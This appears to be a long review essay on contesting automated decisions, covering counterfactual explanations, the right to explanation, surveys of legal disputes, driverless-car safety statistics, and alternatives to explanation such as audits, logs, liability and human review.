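Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set this out as a contrast with recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change. Someone contesting it believes that the bank has made a mistake. To say what would count as a mistake, they start from the decision the bank would make if it had perfect information about the odds:

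approve if p(x) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true values for the inputs the bank has chosen, p(x) is the actual proportion of people with those values who repay, and τ is the lowest proportion the bank will accept. In practice the bank has only a model's estimate of p and whatever figures are in its file. A refusal is wrong by the bank's own standard if p(x) is at least τ. It is also wrong in a stronger sense if this applicant would have repaid.

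Freiesleben and colleagues then prove that common explanation methods cannot establish either kind of mistake, even when combined with sound common sense. For example, under the loan rule, an applicant with an income of 50, one missed payment and a debt of €10,010 incurs the combined penalty and scores just under 40 points, so the bank refuses the loan. They would learn from a counterfactual explanation that owing €10 less would have given them exactly 50 points and the loan. That looks absurd, and if two such similar people should get the same decision, the bank has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake might be approving the person who owes €10 less, in which case the refused applicant has no claim.

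LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, gives even weaker grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. The bank's model's estimates are then probably wrong for some similar applicants, but they may all still fall on the correct side of the approval threshold. Anchors, which finds a short rule that nearly always produces the same decision, can at best show that the model decides some similar case wrongly. Most models make some errors, so neither explanation gives the bank a reason to reverse the refusal being contested.

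Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could help someone contest a decision. The most straightforward is proof that the file is wrong, together with a test showing that the correct figures would change the decision. The test is needed because correcting one error may not be enough. If the missed payment belonged to another customer, correcting it would still leave the original applicant 5 points short, so they would need to find another error, such as a debt overstated by €5,000. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and run the model on corrected values.

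They also count disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a bank could have chosen any of 100 models, of which 40 would approve the applicant and 60 would refuse. Either approval or refusal is correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person:

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

This can expose an arbitrary decision, but the smaller share can never exceed one half, so this lower limit cannot show that a refusal was probably wrong. Models also tend to disagree about people near the threshold, and a bank that approved all of these people would in effect lower its threshold. Disagreement seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

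Finally, an applicant might offer relevant facts that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Similarly, a student flagged by software for cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues show that extra evidence does not make an ideal predictor less accurate on average. But a bank's model usually has no input for a job contract, so the outcome depends on whether the applicant can persuade an employee to take it into account.

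### Enough for a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review. They argue that a person needs only the second to contest a decision. By that standard, the applicant with €10 too much debt might be able to contest the decision, because someone at the bank ought to check whether such a sharp cut-off makes sense.

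Huang and Grote also find that one kind of counterfactual is powerful on its own. If an employer's model would have given a rejected candidate an interview had the candidate been white, with everything else the same, the candidate has a serious ground for complaint. This is consistent with the proof by Freiesleben and colleagues that counterfactuals are not enough, because they consider only whether a decision is accurate by the decision maker's own standards and deliberately set discrimination aside. A counterfactual about race can show that an employer used an unacceptable reason without showing that the candidate would have been good at the job.

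Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Like the lender who never mentioned the effect of gender, an employer can truthfully say that one more year of experience would have been enough, without saying whether race affected the decision. Advice about what to change rarely provides evidence of discrimination, because it covers things people can change, such as their experience, rather than their race.

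Checking for discrimination takes more tests when characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Ruling out discrimination involving n characteristics, each with one alternative value, means testing 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

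People may also need expert knowledge to see that an explanation is wrong for them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue because of his diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the reason sounds sensible. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He can use the explanation only if he knows about the link between diet, iron and fatigue.

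A counterfactual is an unreliable way to catch a simple error in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, and she knows hers is already lower, she will see that something is wrong. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may never suspect a mistake. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her its figures and ask whether they are correct.

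Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from case workers who know the system and the subject. The people affected, rather than the decision maker, would then choose which counterfactuals to examine, but Huang and Grote acknowledge that this could reveal private data or business secrets and would be expensive. They also assume that the decision is fully automated. When an employee makes the final decision, the applicant also has to find out how much the score influenced that employee.

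### What 168 disputes show

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveys 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries, in which people formally challenged algorithmic decisions about matters such as jobs, credit, housing and public benefits. For each dispute, Stewart recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision and whether the people challenging it had obtained evidence about the system. A case counted as a success if it ended in a favourable judgment or court order, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

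| Explanation given | Successes with evidence about the system | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Whether people could contest a wrong decision seems to have depended heavily on access to evidence and very little on the quality of the explanation. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, for example, obtained $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after the pattern of results showed that its software was screening out older applicants. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the defendant could not check how COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, had weighed the facts about him, but Wisconsin's highest court allowed its use in his sentencing.

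These figures are much weaker than they look. Stewart accepts that strong cases may be both more likely to win and more likely to obtain evidence, and that lawyers turn away people who cannot prove anything. The survey also drew partly on regulators' published settlements and findings, which are successes almost by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having at least partial access to evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, such as that it penalised people over 50. Some people may therefore have been counted as having evidence because they already had a good case.

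Stewart's study has very few resolved cases without evidence, and its tables disagree slightly on the number, with 11 in one and 13 in another. One researcher also did all the coding. Even so, the main pattern is probably at least partly real, since someone who can't test a claim will usually struggle to prove it.

Challengers with evidence did not always win. Six cases against online platforms failed even though the challengers had examined the algorithms in detail. Stewart attributes these failures to an American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Money also affects who can get evidence. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had it in all 85 of their resolved cases, but an individual applicant cannot expect the same.

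Stewart proposes giving individuals what he calls counterfactual interrogation rights. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system and could submit up to 50 altered applications. The organisation would have to run the same version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though it would not automatically have to give her an interview.

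This goes further than the counterfactuals a bank chooses to send, and it resembles the access that Bordt and colleagues wanted for examiners. Fifty tests would be more than enough to work out the loan rule, which may worry the bank, but too few to cover the 1,023 combinations of ten characteristics. Nearly any refusal turns into an approval if the applicant invents a high enough income, so only changes that ought not to matter can count as evidence of a wrong decision. Maria's employer might argue that her graduation year should matter because it shows how recent her training is as well as how old she is. Stewart would have regulators define which changes to test and an adjudicator settle disputes over whether a change should matter.

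A dishonest organisation could make its test version behave better than the real one, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and compulsory records of how the two versions process applications.

### Reasons that a court would recognise

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people refused a loan are given the wrong kind of explanation. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce lists of numbers that help developers improve a model, but Górski thinks a borrower who received these numbers, the source code and the weights would still have nothing to act on. Górski wants the lender to set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and then argue from them to the decision.

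A court judgment is the model for explanations that help people contest a decision. It must give the parties reasons they can examine and answer, but it need not describe the judge's mood or brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert also cannot simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski argues that a bank, similarly, should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

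A borrower whose email provider had lowered their credit score would benefit if the lender had to justify using that information at all. EU consumer credit law requires lenders to use relevant information about a person's finances, so the borrower could, without understanding the model, dispute whether their email provider is relevant.

But Górski's criticism of technical explanations goes too far. It rests partly on studies in which lawyers struggled to interpret highlighted text and other output from these methods. Refused borrowers may well struggle with such output too, but most people could understand being told that an income of 65 would have secured approval, which is also a technical explanation. Górski's own survey of the methods includes advice that a borrower could follow, such as cancelling credit cards.

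If the justification is separated from the process that produced the decision, a bank's letter refusing a loan could be persuasive without being faithful to that process. A judge's private motives matter less because a higher court can examine whether the stated reasons support the result, but a borrower often has to ask for a review from the same bank that refused the loan. It would be safer to require both a faithful account of what affected the score and a defence of using it.

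### An explanation as a first step

A defender of explanations can accept most of this and reply that people have to suspect an error before they can look for evidence of it. Freiesleben and colleagues allow that signs of an error nearby can be a starting point. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the customer could tell from the favourable score the agency sent her that its account could not be complete, though the score did not prove what had gone wrong.

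Stewart's survey cannot settle how often this happens, because everyone in it had already decided to complain. A person who never learned that software was involved, or who received a plausible but false reason, would probably not appear in the data. The finding that explanations made no difference therefore applies to disputes that had already begun. The effect on all wrong decisions depends on more steps:

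share of wrong decisions corrected = share that people suspect × share of those they contest × share of those they win

If people suspected an error in 10% of wrong refusals and contested 10% of those, fewer than 1% of the wrong refusals would be corrected, even if 93% of challenges succeeded. Both 10% figures are invented, because there appears to be no reliable count of how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision, how many challenge it, and how many succeed without going to court or a regulator. An accurate explanation could help people suspect more of these errors, but to win they would usually also need their own data, a chance to test the system, and someone with the power to change the decision.

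## Should explanation be a condition of deployment?

People seldom win disputes with an explanation alone, and current methods often cannot show why a deep network made a decision. A government could ban systems whose decisions cannot be explained from important uses, or it could judge systems by their results instead of requiring explanations. Philosophers have defended versions of both policies. They disagree mainly about whether someone can have a fair complaint against a system that is usually right.

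### Acting for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't avoid punishment by obeying rules he doesn't know, and he can't show that he is innocent. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, DC, which introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to identify badly performing teachers. Teachers whom the city fired could find nobody to explain why.

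These people lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected. People have a strong interest in this ability wherever an institution they cannot realistically avoid has power over them.

Stewart's survey of disputes suggested that evidence matters more than explanation, but Vredenburgh answers that people may need an explanation to use the evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it. To dispute the test, they would have needed to know why the employer thought it was relevant to the job.

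On Vredenburgh's account, an interest becomes a right only if the burden of protecting it is tolerable. A lender, for example, would therefore owe people the general rule behind its decisions, its reasons for having that rule, and free access to an expert who could help them use this information, but not a full explanation of each calculation. In Australia, a government program estimated fortnightly income by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly, and wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the program had processed their own case.

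That worked because the published rule was the one actually used. A simple rule fitted to a deep network will be wrong about some people, so Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation must sometimes rule out using the network. It does so when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, and they have no chance to learn how to meet the criteria.

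Cordasco and Véliz (2026) reply that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right. Explanations that serve it have to be true and open to checking, and that requirement conflicts with accuracy when nobody can fix the criteria in advance. An employer choosing a research director, for example, may recognise the best candidate without being able to write down a rule that would have picked them. Cordasco and Véliz still think that legality, fairness or trust can justify a full explanation in particular cases. Lending is an intermediate case, because a bank knows in advance that it wants repayment but has to discover which facts predict it.

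### Faults that tests can miss

The safety argument for explanation is that a system can pass its tests while following a rule that will fail elsewhere. A test result is an average over the situations in the test:

error rate = Σ (share of cases in each situation × error rate in that situation)

If one situation makes up 1 in 100,000 test cases, failing in it every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to a system's error rate. The same fault could be serious in a place where the situation is common. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model was a more dangerous fault of this kind.

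But an explanation exposes a bad rule only if somebody recognises it as bad. Buijsman concedes that people could work out the moon error from the behaviour alone, since the moon has the colour and shape of the light. More varied testing might have found the error sooner than any study of the network. The argument for explanation is stronger for faults like the asthma rule, which more data from the same hospitals would never have revealed.

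### Judging by results

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London made a well-known argument from medicine against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and patients had good reason to take it because it worked. London concludes, in Buijsman's summary, that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients when nobody understands the causes of a disease. Some patients would go undiagnosed, and others would have unnecessary tests.

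The comparison with drugs is fair only if the evidence is equally good. A clinical trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others, so it measures what happens when doctors use it. A model's accuracy on old records does not measure what happens when people use the model, as the asthma case showed. London's argument is therefore much stronger for an unexplained system that has passed a trial in real use than for one that has only predicted past data well. A bank could run something like a trial by lending to a random sample of people its model would refuse, since it otherwise never learns which of them would have repaid.

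Buijsman adds that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when people make the final choice. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and put in less effort.

Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who ask for explanations usually want something else, such as accuracy, fairness or safety, which engineers can check directly. To find discrimination, an auditor can compare outcomes between groups without examining how the model works. New York's financial regulator made roughly this comparison for the Apple Card. The results were better evidence about sex discrimination than an explanation of any one credit limit, but they did not tell the couples who had complained why they received their limits. Someone must also choose which groups to compare, and the comparisons may miss a fault that affects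 people with an unusual combination of circumstances.

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. According to Robinson (2024), they mean that bias and motivated reasoning make human decisions at least as inscrutable as AI decisions. The Tempe crash gives them some support, because the operator's account of the last few seconds was wrong and the car's data corrected it.

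Buijsman replies that even imperfect human explanations are useful, because other people can question them and decide whether the reasons are good. Also, an applicant misjudged by one loan officer may do better with another, whose prejudices are different, but a bank that uses a single model will make the same mistake about that applicant in every branch. This seems a good reason to expect more from a widely used model than from one employee, though it doesn't show that we should demand explanation rather than testing.

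### Doubts about the right itself

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people can have a right to them. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant may want to know why this matters. Loan history might indicate responsible use of credit, or it might only indicate wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. Taylor argues that a neural network has no reasons of this kind, and compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. Even if the answers existed, getting them would require far more scrutiny of companies than bank managers ever faced.

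Taylor would look at outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without finding out how it happens. But the bank decided to use loan history, and it can have reasons for that even if its model can't. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret too. The law can overcome that secrecy, since a court can order a bank to justify itself. Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. The mortgage applicant could not learn from approval rates what to change.

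Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because a mistake that only an explanation would have revealed goes uncounted when nobody gives one.

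Savulescu, Babic and Cohen would replace explanation with justification. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), they argue that people can trust a model if someone can justify its decisions, even if nobody can explain them. A justification might satisfy a regulator deciding whether to allow a model, but it does not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) offer a different account of what is wrong with some opaque systems. They think decision makers owe people duties of consideration, both in gathering information and in acting on it, and that using an automated system can violate these duties. On this view, the refused borrower's complaint would be that the bank did not take enough care over their case, and an explanation would be one way for the bank to show that it had.

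### The record of driverless cars

Driving is probably the best case for judging AI by its results, because crashes are relatively easy to count and a good explanation doesn't make up for frequent crashes. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. The researchers worked for Waymo and built their human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

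An insurance study measured safety by liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people:

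reduction = 1 − Waymo's rate / human rate = 1 − 1.28 / 4.06 = 68%

Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, cover 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance than the human benchmark.

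| Comparison | Driverless miles | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes | 68% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Injury crashes | 82% |

The human benchmark is the most disputable part of these comparisons, because people do not report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also stresses how hard it is to sort through the data on driverless cars. But the gap is large enough that even a fairly big error would not close it. If the true human rate in the IIHS study were a quarter lower, Waymo's rate would still be 58% below it.

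Waymo's crash results varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the overall result. A regulator in a new city should therefore not assume the average will apply there.

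Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Waymo's September figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at the national average 271 million miles would produce only about three:

expected deaths = 271 million × 1.2 / 100 million ≈ 3.3

chance of no deaths = e^(−3.3) ≈ 4%

A fleet no safer than average would still have about a 4% chance of recording no deaths, and a difference of one or two deaths could be luck. The national average includes rural highways, which makes it a poor benchmark for city taxis. Past mileage also cannot rule out a fault in the next software update, which could affect every car at once.

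Still, this is strong evidence that people can establish a good deal about safety without explaining every decision a network makes. If regulators had kept Waymo off the road until somebody could explain every decision, there would likely have been hundreds more injury crashes. But the evidence does not extend to every driverless car. Waymo's cars have lidar, detailed maps and remote support staff, and a company with a different design has to establish its own safety record.

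Someone hurt in one of the 185 or so crashes may want to know whether the taxi or another driver caused the crash, whether the taxi could have avoided it, and who will pay. They can't learn this from the averages. The 841 is also a net figure. Driverless cars can prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause a few that a human driver would not have, as when the Cruise taxi drove on with a pedestrian underneath.

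### What could stand in for an explanation

Companies and regulators have several other ways to hold a system's owner to account, and each answers a different question.

| Substitute | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Is the system competent enough to use? | How it will behave in situations nobody tested |
| Outcome audit | How well does it work in use, and for whom? | Whether a particular decision was right |
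| Complete log | What happened in this case? | Why a network produced the output in the log |
| Safety case | Why did the company think the system was safe enough? | Whether its argument held in this case |
| Strict liability | Who pays for the harm? | What went wrong |
| Human review | Will a person reconsider this decision? | Whether the reviewer knows enough to correct it |

Testing can be enough to reject a system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they examined. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, and the tests uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. These results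 would be enough for a regulator to keep the system off public roads without an explanation of its network.

An outcome audit, by contrast, often leads to a demand for an explanation. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law uses a rule of thumb for hiring, which Vredenburgh mentions:

selection ratio = hiring rate of one group / hiring rate of the most successful group

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If an employer hires 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 0.75, and the employer may have to justify its method. The audit shows the disparity, but someone still has to determine whether there is a good reason for it.

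Logs and safety cases are more useful together. Suppose a company states in its safety case that its cars stay still after hitting a person. If the cars log what they hit and how they moved afterwards, an investigator can use the logs to show when that claim is false. A safety case without claims specific enough to test this way offers little evidence beyond the company's own confidence.

Strict liability means that a company pays for harm even if nobody proves that it was careless. British law partly follows this approach by making the insurer pay when an authorised self-driving car causes an injury while driving itself. Product liability is usually narrower, since the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. If the product is a black box, that can require an explanation they don't have. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the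 market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

Liability also gives insurers a reason to measure risk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* considers how to price cover for driverless cars that enter a new area. Credibility weighting is a standard actuarial method, and in its basic form it combines local experience with experience from elsewhere:

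estimated claim rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere

Z, the weight given to local claims, rises from 0 towards 1 as local evidence accumulates. If cars had one claim per million miles elsewhere but three per million in the new city, and Z were 0.2, the estimate would be 1.4 claims per million miles. The insurer can raise the premium without knowing why the new city is harder for the cars. Pricing the risk this way works for injuries because claims have a monetary value. But a wrongly refused phone contract may cost the customer so little that a duty to compensate them would hardly change the company's behaviour.

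Human review is the only substitute in the table that directly provides a way to change a decision, but a reviewer who only checks the model's answer will often accept it. Buijsman therefore recommends using AI differently. In one arrangement at a health insurer, a model approves straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who decide without its help. Employees can explain every rejection because they made the decision themselves. Buijsman concludes that the final decision has to be explainable, even if an AI system that contributed to it is not.

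A bank could copy Buijsman's arrangement by letting a model approve loans but never refuse them. But the Dutch childcare benefits system divided the work similarly, and its model was more likely to send non-citizens to a caseworker. A person who faces closer scrutiny than others has grounds to complain about the selection itself, even if a human can explain the final decision. The arrangement therefore needs an outcome audit of who gets sent for review, and probably a rule that payments continue during the review.

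### When one person is owed a reason

Whether an AI system's results can replace an explanation depends partly on whether anyone can check them. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) separates AI outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't. If a system marks a suspicious area on a scan and a biopsy then finds cancer, the patient has little need to know which pixels mattered. But when a model refuses someone a loan, that person can't prove it wrong by repaying.

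Whether to require an explanation also depends on what the person could do with it. Nobody needs a reason for each small movement of a steering wheel, and a regulator can judge millions of them by the crash rate. But someone refused a benefit could use the reason to correct the facts, meet the requirement next time, or argue that the rule behind the refusal is unjust. When the state makes the decision, Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, also regard adequate reasons as an important part of respecting people's agency, which would make them valuable even to a claimant who is certain to lose.

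The reason can sometimes be very short. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light. The driver needs to know what the camera recorded, but not how the software recognised the car. The post adds that for some low-stakes decisions, an explanation is more of a luxury than a necessity.

The same system can require an explanation in one situation and not in another. A carmaker may owe nobody an explanation of how its car brakes on an ordinary day, but after a crash it owes one to the person the car has hit. To produce that explanation, investigators need the sensor data, the exact software version and a way to replay the event. A sensible condition for deploying driverless cars would be that the company can supply all three, even if the car cannot produce the explanation itself. The condition would have to be stricter for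 lenders and benefit agencies, because every refusal affects someone who may need to respond to it.

Whether banks should have to explain fraud decisions is a harder question. A bank can judge its fraud model by how much money the model saves over millions of payments, but each blocked payment affects a particular customer, and a detailed reason might help criminals avoid detection. If a phone call can release the payment within minutes, quick human review may be all the customer needs. But if the bank closes the account and the customer cannot open another, they lose something they can hardly live without, and the bank should have to tell them, or at least an independent reviewer, what it suspects they did.
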